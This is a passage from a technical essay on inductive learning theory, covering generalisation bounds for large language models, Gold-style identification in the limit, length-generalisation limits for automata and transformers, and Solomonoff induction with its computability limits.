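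This defence is sound, largely because it incorporates Pearl's point. "Simple" now describes a class that excludes a lot in advance. A small class of very wiggly curves counts as simple, so the argument doesn't support the familiar preference for smooth curves over wiggly ones. Sterkenburg suggests a partial explanation of why simple rules and small classes so often go together. Under most measures of a single rule's complexity, there are many more complex rules than simple ones, so people who try simple rules first are usually searching a small class.

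### Structural risk minimisation

A small class, however, may contain no good rule. The true risk of the rule the learner picks is the sum of the *approximation error*, which is the risk of the best rule in the class, and the *estimation error*, which is the additional risk from failing to pick that best rule. A larger class tends to have a lower approximation error and a higher estimation error.

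Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed a way to let the data help with this choice in 1974, called *structural risk minimisation*. Before seeing the data, the user arranges a sequence of classes, such as polynomials of degree one, two, three and so on. The nth class gets a weight w(n), and the weights add up to at most 1. The learner then picks the rule with the lowest total of training error and penalty, where the penalty is, up to a constant factor,

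√((d + ln(1/w(n)) + ln(1/δ)) / m)

and d is the capacity of the class.

Suppose two classes have capacities 10 and 1,000 and equal weights, with δ = 0.05 and the constant set to 1. With 10,000 examples, the penalties are about 0.04 and 0.32, so the flexible class is preferred only if it lowers the training error by at least 28 percentage points. With a million examples, an improvement of about 3 points is enough, so the preference for the simpler class weakens as data accumulate. The description-length rule behind the Occam bound is a special case in which each class contains a single rule and the weight is 2^(−L).

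Critics say such a method is good only if the truth happens to lie early in the sequence. The philosopher John Norton holds that appeals to simplicity in induction merely stand in for background facts about the subject. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues compared error bounds in 2022 and found that the penalty helps in a "simple world" but worsens the bound in a "complex" one.

Sterkenburg replies that the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. Suppose there are 100 classes, each containing the one before, with capacities from 1 to 100. If the best rule is in the 25th class, the error term is a little over half what it would be for a learner that searched the largest class without a penalty. If the best rule appears only in the last class, the error term is about 2 per cent larger than that learner's. An unlucky user will also tend to notice, because the chosen rule will have a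 high training error or come from late in the sequence. The user can then choose different classes.

That is a good reason to put the classes in some order and penalise the later ones, but not to prefer any particular order. A user who arranged the polynomials differently before seeing the data would get guarantees of the same form, and would do better or worse depending on how early the good rules came in that order.

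### Compression bounds for large language models

The capacity of a neural network grows with its number of weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, and large networks can even fit random labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the classical bounds are *vacuous* for such networks, meaning that they exclude nothing of interest. The Occam bound depends instead on the description of the one network that training produced, so it can be useful if that network compresses well, even though the class is huge.

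For a network that doesn't fit perfectly, the bound becomes

true risk ≤ training risk + Δ √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m),

where Δ is the range of the loss and L is the compressed size in bits. It belongs to a family called *PAC-Bayes* bounds. These replace 2^(−L) with any prior chosen before seeing the data, and they also cover learners that output a weighted mixture of rules, with a penalty for moving the mixture far from the prior.

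*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first such bounds that guarantee a large language model predicts better than random guessing. These models predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Tokens in the same document are not independent, so the researchers counted each document as one example. They also used an unusual training method to make the models compressible. The starting weights came from a random seed, which takes few bits to record, and training adjusted only a short list of numbers that determined all the changes to the weights.

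For a compressible version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the researchers could guarantee a loss of at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. They could also guarantee that its top guess would be wrong at most 96.41 per cent of the time. For a model of the same design with ordinary training, the bound was 70.76 bits, which is useless because it is higher than the loss from random guessing. Yet the ordinary model predicted held-out text far better, with a loss of 4.35 bits against 10.53 for the compressible model, which often wrote ungrammatical sentences.

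A year later, in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) found a way to count tokens instead of documents. With 1.2 trillion examples, they no longer needed extreme compression. They rounded the weights of existing models to between 2 and 4 bits each. At 2 bits, the 70 billion weights of LLaMA2-70B take up about 140 billion bits, or one bit for every eight or nine tokens. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which people use and which writes good text.

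But the new bound covers less, because it averages over the contexts in the training text and redraws only the next token. The bound therefore doesn't apply to a sentence with an unfamiliar beginning. The researchers argue that the bounded quantity is still informative, because many different tokens could follow most contexts. In GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of this quantity also had a 97.9 per cent correlation with average accuracy on other tasks. That is encouraging, but a correlation among related models is much weaker than a theorem about new contexts would be.

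In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tightened the token-level bound by accounting for how much the loss varies. They studied the Pythia models at about 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. In their illustration, a typical model has a training loss of about 2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the bound adds about 1.8. A loss of 3.8 nats is like choosing among 45 equally likely tokens, compared with seven for a loss of 2 nats and all 50,000 for random guessing. The guarantee is loose but far from vacuous, and it improves as the models grow.

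Rounding the weights has a drawback as a measure of complexity because the description grows with the model's size, even if the model has learned very little. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training process instead. A "student" model generates candidate texts for its own training, and a "teacher" model that has seen real data selects among them. Anyone with the student's starting point and the random seed can generate the same candidates, so the description only has to record the selections, which take few bits when the student and teacher nearly agree.

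This method describes models trained at the 20-to-1 ratio in about one bit per weight. Using one bit instead of four reduces the largest term of the bound from about 1.5 nats to about 0.4. For models with billions of weights, Qiu and colleagues obtained tighter bounds than 4-bit rounding would give even if rounding did not worsen the models' predictions. Larger models also needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss. When the researchers trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was tightest after about one pass and then worsened, as expected if the model had begun to memorise the data. The guarantee applies to the student, not the teacher. Calculating the code's length is practical, but producing the code itself would take too long.

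A related measure also seems to track generalisation in image classifiers. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) adds up how much worse a network predicts its data during training than at the end. On two standard small-image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this total correlated with the generalisation gap at above 0.9. The paper's theorem covers only a finite test set fixed in advance, and extending it to all future cases is an open problem.

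None of these bounds explains why training finds networks that fit the data and also compress well. Finzi and colleagues can infer from the training curve that a model contains relatively little information, but they acknowledge that they cannot explain why the curve has that shape. They also point out that predicting the next token of natural text is not the same as writing good text, which may matter more to a model's users.

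## How much data does it take to identify a rule exactly?

The error bounds above allow a few wrong answers, but identifying a rule exactly means getting every input right, including inputs longer than any in the data. No finite sample guarantees this for all computable rules, but a learner can sometimes reach two weaker goals. It may eventually settle on the true rule, with no limit known in advance on how much data that takes. If it is told how complex the rule can be, it may find the rule within a known amount of data.

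### Settling on the truth without knowing it

E. Mark Gold studied the first goal in 1967. A learner receives an endless sequence of examples and guesses a rule after each one. It *identifies the rule in the limit* if, after some finite time, its guess is correct and never changes again. The setting involves no probabilities, and the examples can come in any order as long as every input eventually appears.

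One learner that succeeds lists the candidate rules from simplest to most complex and always guesses the first one that fits every example so far. Suppose the true rule is 1,000th on the list. Any earlier rule that differs from it gives a wrong answer on some input, and that input will eventually appear. The learner therefore changes its guess at most 999 times and then keeps the true rule, because every later example fits it.

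The proof doesn't require the rules to be listed from simplest to most complex. Any order works if every rule has a finite place in the list, and the order affects only which rules the learner reaches early.

The learner also never finds out that it has succeeded, because the true rule may be one further down the list that differs from its guess only on data it hasn't seen yet. This kind of guarantee therefore allows any behaviour over any finite stretch of data. Barman and colleagues add that the guarantee doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, because it assumes that the learner's words keep the same meaning as the data grow, which the sceptic disputes.

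The learner needs a list of rules that it can test. We can list all programs, but some never finish on some inputs, and no general method can tell which ones. This is a real obstacle, because Gold proved that no learner can identify every computable rule in the limit from inputs and outputs alone. Suppose a learner could identify every computable sequence of 0s and 1s by guessing programs as it reads the digits. After any finite beginning, continuing with 0s forever and continuing with 1s forever are both computable, so the learner must eventually name different programs for them. At least one continuation must therefore make it change its current guess. A program can try both until it finds a change, keep the digits that caused it, and repeat the process from there. This produces a computable sequence on which the learner changes its guess forever.

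*Learning Algorithms in the Limit* describes two ways around the obstacle. One is to consider only rules that some program can carry out within a time limit, such as a fixed power of the input's length. The other is to give the learner, with each example, an approximate upper bound on how long the computation took. The learner can then drop a candidate that runs for too long instead of waiting for it to finish.

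### Learning from positive examples only

So far the learner has seen the right answer for each input, whether yes or no. Children learning to talk mostly hear sentences and seldom hear a list of non-sentences. Gold compared these two situations, treating a language as a set of strings. An *informant* tells the learner whether each string belongs to the language, while a *text* lists only the strings that do. According to Gold's abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, the class of context-sensitive languages, which is very broad, is learnable from an informant, but not even the class of regular languages, which a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise, is learnable from a text.

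Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, explain the difficulty with sets of integers. Suppose the candidates are "all integers" and, for each integer s, "all integers from s upwards". An adversary shows the learner 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner must eventually guess "from 0 upwards", or it would fail if that were the truth. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards", then does the same from −2. If this continues forever, the adversary shows every integer, so the truth is "all integers", but the learner changes its guess infinitely often. This trick fails with an informant, which labels each number as in or out of the set, because the learner would see the label for −1.

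No fixed number of positive examples is always enough to identify a language, even when there are only two candidates. If the language contains either all strings or only those of even length, the learner can guess "even length" until a string of odd length appears, then switch to "all strings". The learner eventually settles on the right answer if every string in the language eventually appears, but the first string of odd length can come arbitrarily late.

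Producing new members of the set is much easier than identifying the set. Suppose the unknown set is an arithmetic progression that goes up for ever and may also go down for ever, and the learner has seen 7 and 19. The difference, 12, must be a multiple of the unknown step, so 31, 43, 55 and so on must be in the set, although the learner knows neither the step nor where the progression starts. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation in the limit is possible for every countable list of infinite languages, even against an adversary and without probabilistic assumptions.

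Generation is easier partly because the learner can leave out valid answers it isn't sure of. If the true step is 3, a learner that always adds 12 is always right but misses three quarters of the numbers above 19. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) shows that if a collection of languages isn't identifiable from positive examples, no generator can eventually produce only valid strings and also cover the whole language, at least if we can decide which strings the generator is able to output. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) describes a hierarchy of tasks between generation and identification, graded by how much of the language the learner must cover.

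### How long must the inputs be?

*Length generalisation* means giving correct answers on inputs longer than any in the training data. Gold's result implies that a learner with labelled examples can eventually do this for any listable class of rules, but the training inputs it needs might be impractically long. Chen, Ma and Li (2025) therefore ask in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* how long those inputs must be.

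In their setting, a rule labels every string of 0s and 1s yes or no, and the learner sees the correct label for every string up to some length N. The true rule has complexity at most c, measured, for example, by the number of bits in its shortest description. The *length complexity* for c is the smallest N at which some learner can identify every rule of complexity at most c and stay correct as it sees labels for longer strings.

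Chen and colleagues study a learner called the *minimum-complexity interpolator*. (An interpolating rule is one that fits every training example exactly.) It is Gold's learner with a sorted list:

1. List all descriptions in order of complexity, starting with the simplest.
2. Take the next description on the list and check its answers on every training string.
3. If any answer is wrong, return to step 2. Otherwise, output this description and stop.

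No learner can always identify the rule from shorter inputs. Suppose two rules of complexity at most c first disagree on a string of length 12, and every other pair of such rules disagrees on some string of length 12 or less. If the training data stop at length 11, both rules produce the same data, so any learner gives the same output for both and is wrong about at least one. If the data go up to length 12, the interpolator must succeed. Its output fits the data and is no more complex than the true rule, so both have complexity at most c. If they were different rules, they would disagree somewhere in the data.

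Like the Occam bound, this result holds for any measure of complexity, even perverse ones, so it gives no reason to expect the true rule to come early in the list.

Gold's learner can never be certain that its answer is correct. But if we can compute a sufficient length from c, a learner that knows c can wait until the data reach that length and then announce the answer with certainty. Without a limit on complexity, this is impossible even for very modest classes. For example, if the candidates are all languages with finitely many strings, a string longer than any seen so far may still belong to the language.

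All this assumes unlimited computing power. Even for simple machines, finding the smallest one that fits the data is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Finite automata

A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, changing state as it goes, and outputs yes or no depending on the state it ends in. For example, a two-state automaton can determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s by switching states at every 1.

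A ten-state automaton can count 1s and answer yes once it has read nine of them. It answers no to all 511 strings of length eight or less, so a learner given only those strings will choose the one-state automaton that always answers no. At length nine, a single string (nine 1s) rules out that choice. But the data still fit another ten-state automaton, which requires nine 1s *in a row* and restarts its count at every 0. The two ten-state automata first disagree at length ten, on strings such as 1011111111.

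Chen and colleagues prove that inputs up to length 2n − 2 are always enough for an automaton with n states. With ten states this means length 18, which the proof reaches by adding three numbers:

- A string of at most 9 symbols leads from the start to any state, because a shortest path never visits a state twice.
- 1 more symbol shows where the automaton goes next from that state.
- At most 8 further symbols tell any two states apart. The yes and no answers already divide the states into two groups. Each extra symbol of lookahead must split at least one group further until all ten states are separate, which takes at most eight steps.

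There are 2^19 − 1 = 524,287 binary strings of length 18 or less, counting the empty one. Each additional state adds two to the maximum length and roughly quadruples the number of strings, so twenty states would require about 550 billion strings.

Most of those strings are redundant. In 1978 Gold showed that for finite-state transducers, similar machines that produce output as they read, a well-chosen set of examples can be much smaller, growing only as a power of the number of states. But the teacher has to know the machine to choose them. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* proves that there is no computable limit on the size of the teaching set for the class of all rules that a program can carry out in time proportional to the input's length, even if the learner watches the program's outward behaviour step by step.

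### Grammars for which no bound can be computed

A *context-free grammar* builds strings by replacing symbols. If S can become either 0S1 or nothing, then S produces 01, 0011, 000111 and so on. No finite automaton recognises exactly this set, because it would have to count an unlimited number of 0s. We can always check whether a given grammar produces a given string, so Gold's learner will eventually find the right grammar.

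For each complexity c there are finitely many grammars, so some finite length separates every pair that differ. The trouble is that no program can compute such a length from c, or even a generous overestimate of it. Suppose one could. We could then decide whether any two grammars produce the same strings:

1. Let c be the complexity of the more complex grammar.
2. Compute the length N that is supposed to be enough for c.
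3. Check whether the two grammars agree on every string up to length N.

Comparing two grammars of this complexity up to length N would show whether they are the same, because N is long enough to separate any two that differ. But Baker and Book showed in 1974 that no program can decide this question for all pairs of grammars, so no program can compute N.

The converse also holds. If a program can decide whether two descriptions define the same rule, it can go through every pair of complexity at most c, skip the equivalent pairs, and search for the shortest string that separates each remaining pair. The length of the longest such string is the bound. Chen and colleagues thus show that a computable length bound exists exactly when equivalence is decidable.

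For any formula we might program to compute a safe length, there are two grammars that agree on every string up to that length but differ on a longer one. A learner can still find the right grammar, but nobody can say in advance how much data will be enough.

### Transformers as counting programs

Modern language models are mostly *transformers*, neural networks in which each position in a text collects information from earlier positions through a step called *attention*. Attention spread equally over the earlier positions can compute what fraction of their symbols have some property, which is a form of counting. C-RASP is a small programming language built on this idea. At each position in a string, a C-RASP program can count the positions so far that meet some condition, add and subtract such counts, compare the results with constants, and combine the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not".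 The result at the last position is the program's answer.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of checking brackets nested at most four deep. At every position, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones must be between 0 and 4, and at the end the difference must be 0. A program for this check has two layers, because it first compares the counts at each position and then checks that every position passed.

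Chen and colleagues found computable bounds for one-layer C-RASP programs and for some two-layer ones. For one layer, the sufficient length grows with the square of the largest constant in the program. Yang and colleagues later proved that no computable bound exists for two-layer programs in general. The two results are compatible because the earlier paper's two-layer class excludes constants like the 4 in the bracket example and cannot express bounded nesting.

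The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists. Yang and colleagues turn each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts some string if and only if the equation has a solution. They first break the equation into steps of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z. Each variable has its own letter, and a string represents a solution when each letter appears as many times as the value of its variable.

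Constants and sums only require comparing counts, but multiplication needs a trick. For 3 · 2 = 6, the string is

xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y

with three x's, two y's and six z's. The program can see only running totals, so it cannot directly measure the length of each block of z's. The capital letters solve this by cancelling the previous block. At every y, the program checks that the z's outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's, and at every Y it checks that the two are equal. Every block of z's must then be as long as the block of x's. The full program joins such strings with separators and checks that each variable has the same value throughout.

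If we could decide whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one string, we could solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable. So no algorithm can always tell whether a program is equivalent to one that always answers no, and by Chen and colleagues' theorem, there is no computable length bound.

The result also holds for transformers that round their numbers to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention, because these recognise exactly the same languages as C-RASP. Such transformers are idealised, since they can count exactly over inputs of any length. A transformer that also rounds inside attention, as one on real hardware must, can count only up to a threshold. A computable bound then exists, but it is exponential in the size of the transformer. Yang and colleagues show that the worst case is in fact exponential, using rules such as "the string contains at least 2^p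 a's". For p = 20, this rule gives the same answer as "always no" on every string shorter than 1,048,576 letters, although writing the threshold down takes only about 20 bits.

These theorems apply to every learner, even one that sees all strings up to length N and searches perfectly, so better training methods will not overcome them. But they describe the hardest rules in a class, and the rule a user cares about may be much easier to learn. For example, an ideal learner restricted to one-layer programs can learn "more a's than b's" from short strings. The theorems also require correct answers at every length, though a model that works up to a million symbols may be enough in practice. Finally, they concern how long the training strings must be, not how many are needed. Yang and colleagues leave open whether a modest number of very long strings could be enough for transformers that round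 everywhere.

### Addition beyond the training length

In experiments, transformers often handle inputs somewhat longer than those they saw in training, but get worse as the inputs grow longer still. Yang and colleagues suggest that their theorems give one reason, since a learner may need to see unfeasibly long strings. This is plausible for complicated rules but seems a poor explanation of failures on addition. If we write a binary sum in columns and read it from right to left, an automaton can check it with three states, "no carry", "carry" and "already wrong". With three states, the formula 2n − 2 gives a length of four columns, and there are only 4,681 ways to fill up to four columns with bits. An ideal learner choosing among finite automata could identify addition from those cases, each labelled correct or incorrect.

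Trained language models do far worse. Barman and colleagues trained several small models further on 50,000 addition problems each, with numbers of up to n digits, and tested them on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. For models marked "number features" in the table below, the researchers added a numerical code for each number to the input and trained the model to keep track of things like carries. For those marked "column positions", they labelled the digits to show which ones line up.

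| Model | Longest numbers in training | Extra structure | Accuracy at trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | none | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | number features | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | none | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | number features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
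| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | column positions | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | none | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | number features | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

Accuracy falls from 94 per cent to almost zero when the numbers grow by a digit or two, a drop too large for occasional slips to explain. Column positions contain no instructions for adding or carrying, but they helped Qwen3-0.6B most at the longest lengths. They change the model's inductive bias, so the same 20-digit examples lead it to a rule that works on longer numbers.

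Better internal information about the sum was not enough for the model to add longer numbers. In the plain Llama model, a simple probe of the internal state could read the last digit of the sum only 12.7 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. With number features, this rose to 84.8 per cent, but the model still failed almost completely on numbers three or four digits longer than those in training.

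Other experiments have had more success. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Nogueira and colleagues in which models trained on 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones, but models trained on 30 digits generalised to 60. More data made little difference past a certain point, and in the 15-digit case, increasing model size from 50 million to 3 billion weights also made little difference. On formal-language tasks, Huang and colleagues (2025) saw transformers generalise from length 50 to length 150, and two other groups reported success from length 40 up to 500. Huang and colleagues also found that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a C-RASP program can express. This supports the idea that transformers favour certain rules, and that length generalisation works when the intended rule is one of them.

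A learner can have the right rule and still get a long input wrong by slipping while applying it. Barman and colleagues tried to separate such slips from errors in the rule by giving larger models an explicit column-by-column procedure for addition and requiring them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 per cent of the sums right with 5-digit numbers and 39 per cent with 35-digit numbers. If the chance of a slip were the same in every column, its accuracy at 35 digits would be about 48 per cent, so slips could account for most of the decline. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82 per cent to zero, whereas the same calculation would give about 25 per cent.

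These models date from 2024 and 2025, so we can infer little from the figures about how well the strongest current systems add. Correct answers are also weak evidence of which rule a model followed. Qwen3-32B got 90 five-digit sums right, but its written steps carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of them.

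## How does a prior over all computer programs predict?

Gold's learner always guesses the first rule on its list that fits, so a single rule makes each prediction. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed keeping every program that fits and letting them vote, with more votes for shorter programs. His method, Solomonoff induction, has four steps:

1. Choose a programming language in which every program is a string of bits and no complete program forms the start of another, and list all the programs.
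2. Give each program of L bits the weight 2^(−L), so that every further bit halves the weight.
3. Discard the programs whose output contradicts the data.
4. For each possible next symbol, add up the weights of the remaining programs that print it. The symbol's probability is its share of the total.

The weights in step 2 are the *universal prior*, or Solomonoff prior. Suppose that in some language the program for counting upwards takes 18 bits, the one for doubling takes 20, and the one for the circle rule takes 30. The data 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 rule out counting. Doubling has 2^10 times the weight of the circle rule, so if no other programs were left, the next term would be 32 with probability 1,024/1,025. If the next term turned out to be 31, doubling would be ruled out too, and the circle rule would have all the weight. In the full list, however, infinitely many other programs always remain,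 including patched ones like Q.

For a string x of 0s and 1s, let M(x) be the total weight of the programs whose output starts with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over every program p whose output starts with x.

The probability that the next digit is 1 is then M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

M(x) is also the chance that a computer's output begins with x if we toss a coin for each bit of its program. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) connects this with the no-free-lunch theorems, which also start from a uniform distribution, but over rules, whereas Solomonoff's is over strings of program bits. A rule with a short program then gets a large share of the probability, because every sequence of tosses that begins with that program produces the rule.

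The method also covers rules that involve chance, such as "a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time". If μ_i(x) is the probability that rule i gives to the data x, and w_i is the weight of that rule, the prediction comes from the *mixture*

ξ(x) = w_1 μ_1(x) + w_2 μ_2(x) + w_3 μ_3(x) + …

After observing data x, each rule's weight is proportional to w_i μ_i(x), its prior weight times the probability it assigns to the data. For a deterministic rule, μ_i(x) is 1 or 0, so the update keeps or discards the rule. The universal choice of prior weight w_i is 2^(−K), where K is the rule's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program for it. Hutter notes that M and the mixture with these prior weights agree up to a constant factor.

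### Why the errors have a finite total

Suppose a 20-bit program produces a sequence of 0s and 1s, and we always bet on the digit with the larger vote. Whenever we lose a bet, at least half of the voting weight was on the wrong digit, and we discard that weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after k lost bets it is at most 2^(−k). But we never discard the true program, which has weight 2^(−20), so the total can't fall below 2^(−20). We therefore lose at most 20 bets, however long the sequence is.

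A finer measure takes account of confidence. The *log loss* of a prediction is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the symbol that came. This is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 10 bits for a probability of 1 in 1,024. Because the probabilities of successive symbols multiply, their losses add, and the mixture's total loss on x is −log₂ ξ(x). Its *regret* relative to rule i is the amount by which this exceeds the rule's own total loss. All the terms of the mixture are positive or zero, so ξ(x) is at least w_i μ_i(x), and therefore

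regret = −log₂ ξ(x) + log₂ μ_i(x) ≤ −log₂(w_i μ_i(x)) + log₂ μ_i(x) = −log₂ w_i.

With the universal prior, the regret relative to any rule is at most that rule's complexity in bits. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that this bound holds on every sequence. It does not require the data to be i.i.d. or the true rule to be on the list.

If the data do come from some computable source μ, we can also bound the difference between the predicted and the true probabilities. Let x_<t be the symbols before step t. Then

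Σ_t E Σ_a (M(a | x_<t) − μ(a | x_<t))² ≤ K(μ) ln 2,

where a runs over the possible symbols and E is the average over data from μ. This follows from the regret bound, because the expected squared error at each step is at most ln 2 times the expected regret at that step. For a source of 100 bits, the total over an endless sequence is at most 69.3. A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 for each of the two digits, so on average this can happen at most about 3,500 times.

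If the source is noisy, even a predictor that uses its true probabilities will keep making mistakes. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* shows that the universal predictor's additional mistakes grow only as the square root of the number of these unavoidable ones, so the two predictors' error rates converge.

No other prior that a short program can compute gives a much better bound than the prior over all programs. Hutter shows that this prior's bound could be lower only by a constant, and that for most sources a total error proportional to K is unavoidable.

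### Rules that change late

Pierre-Simon Laplace treated the sunrise like a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. After n sunrises, the probability of another is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). Hutter shows that this method works badly for general rules, though it looks sensible for predicting one more day. If we apply it to ravens and see a million black ones, the chance that the next million are also black is only about one half. The chance that all future ravens are black is zero, however many we have seen, because the prior gave zero probability to a bias of exactly 100 per cent. The universal prior gives "always black" a positive probability because the rule has a short program, and the rule's probability approaches 1 as we see more black ravens.

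The probability that the pattern continues never reaches 1, because some of the remaining programs follow the pattern for a long time and then break it. Any rule f for producing 0s and 1s has rivals of the form "follow f until step N, then do the opposite". Such a rival's program consists of f's program, a short instruction and a description of N. By Hutter's bound, describing N takes at most log₂ N + 2 log₂ log₂ N bits, up to a constant. For an N near a million, this is about 20 bits for the digits and at most 9 to mark where they end. Most numbers of that size can't have a much shorter description, because there are too few short descriptions. For most such N, the rival therefore has roughly a millionth of f's weight, or less.

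Round numbers take fewer bits to describe. An ordinary number with as many digits as 10^100 takes more than 330 bits, but 10^100 can be described as "10 to the power of 100", and 10 and 100 have only 11 binary digits in total. A rule that changes at step 10^100 may therefore have more weight than one that changes at an ordinary step near a million.

After n black ravens, the method gives a probability of 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, that the next raven is not black. For most n this is at most about 1/n, but it jumps up when n is a round number. If we count sunrises, the method gives a higher probability of no sunrise on day 2^20 than on an ordinary day near it. Hutter calls such steps "magic numbers" and partly defends the jumps, since engineers did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000, and the number of cells in an early embryo follows the powers of two. The jumps also can't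 be too large or too frequent, because the values of 2^(−K(n)) add up to at most 1. People seldom know exactly when a sequence began, and averaging over possible starting points smooths the jumps out.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) write in *Learning Universal Predictors* that, for an N-bit program, the method "will predict future data perfectly" after fewer than N errors. That may be so, but nobody can work out when the last error will come. Suppose a computable formula D(L) gave a step after which the method makes no more errors on any sequence that a program of at most L bits can produce. We can assume that D(L) is at least L, since any later step would also work. Consider the sequence that is 0 up to step D(L) and 1 from then on. A program for it needs only the formula and the number L, which take roughly log₂ L bits plus a constant. For large L this is far less than L bits,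 so the method should make no errors on this sequence after step D(L). But after a long run of 0s the method predicts another 0, so it makes an error at step D(L) + 1, which contradicts the assumption that such a formula exists.

If someone knows that the true program has at most 1,000 bits, they also know that at most 1,000 predictions will be wrong. But they can't compute a date after which the predictions are safe to rely on.

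### Putnam's diagonal argument

Nobody can carry out step 3 in full, because no general method can distinguish stuck programs from slow ones. We can run all the programs for longer and longer, and add each program's weight to the total once its output matches the data. This estimate of M(x) rises towards the true value, but we never know how far below it the estimate still is.

A cleverer calculation would not solve this problem, because Putnam showed that no computable method eventually detects every computable pattern. He directed his argument at the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction. If a learner makes definite guesses, the sequence that defeats it consists of the opposite of each guess. If a computable predictor p gives probabilities instead, we make each digit the one to which p assigns the lower probability, or 0 if the probabilities are equal.

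The predictor p then loses at least one bit at every step. A program can produce the sequence by running p, so a universal predictor's total loss on that sequence would be at most the program's length. The loss of p grows without limit, so p is not universal.

The sequence that defeats a predictor can be very simple. Laplace's rule first gives 1 a probability of one half, so the first digit is 0. It then gives 1 a probability of one third, so the next digit is 1, which brings the probability back to one half. The sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, and Laplace's rule never gives the correct next digit a probability above one half.

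Solomonoff induction escapes the argument only because it isn't computable. Sterkenburg examines whether a weaker notion of computability could make it count as a usable method. In the 1970s Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, made Solomonoff's idea rigorous by including programs that may get stuck, because no program can list exactly those that never do, but listing all programs is easy. The resulting M is *semi-computable*, meaning a computer can approach its values from below. It dominates every other semi-computable weighting, so a universal element does exist at this level.

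But a prediction is a ratio of two such values. When the estimates of both rise, the ratio may go up or down, so being able to approach M from below doesn't mean that we can do the same for the predictions. Sterkenburg uses another diagonal argument to prove that we can't. Suppose a computer could approach a universal predictor's probabilities from below. We could then build a sequence by writing 1s until the computer confirms that the probability of another 1 is above one half, writing a 0, and repeating these steps forever. The computer must eventually confirm this each time, because endless 1s would be a computable pattern, which a universal predictor eventually detects. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor favours the wrong digit at every 0, so it never settles on the right predictions.

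The predictions are only *limit-computable*. A computer can produce a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right value, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. Accepting all limit-computable methods doesn't avoid Putnam's original argument, which also applies to this larger class if the program that builds the sequence can consult a list of which programs halt. The same argument works at every higher level of computability.

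In practice, anyone who uses the estimates has to stop at some point and make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could decide, it is hard to see how a person or a machine would. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

### Powerful predictors must be complex

Since no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, a more modest aim is to learn all the simple ones. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved that no short program can do this. Suppose a predictor eventually gets every digit right on every sequence of complexity at most n. Flipping each digit it predicts gives a sequence on which it is always wrong, so that sequence must have complexity above n. But a program for that sequence needs only the predictor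 and an instruction to flip its predictions, so the predictor's own complexity must be at least about n.

A predictor of about this size exists. Its program includes a number h, which counts the programs of at most n bits that produce endless sequences. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed enough digits, then uses the output of the first one that matches the data to predict the next digit. Writing down h takes about n bits, but no general method can find it.

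Legg also proved that, for large enough n, no proof in a given formal system can show that a particular predictor has this power. If such a proof existed, a short program could search for it and print the predictor. That program would describe the predictor in only about log₂ n bits, but any such predictor needs about n bits. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable formal systems.

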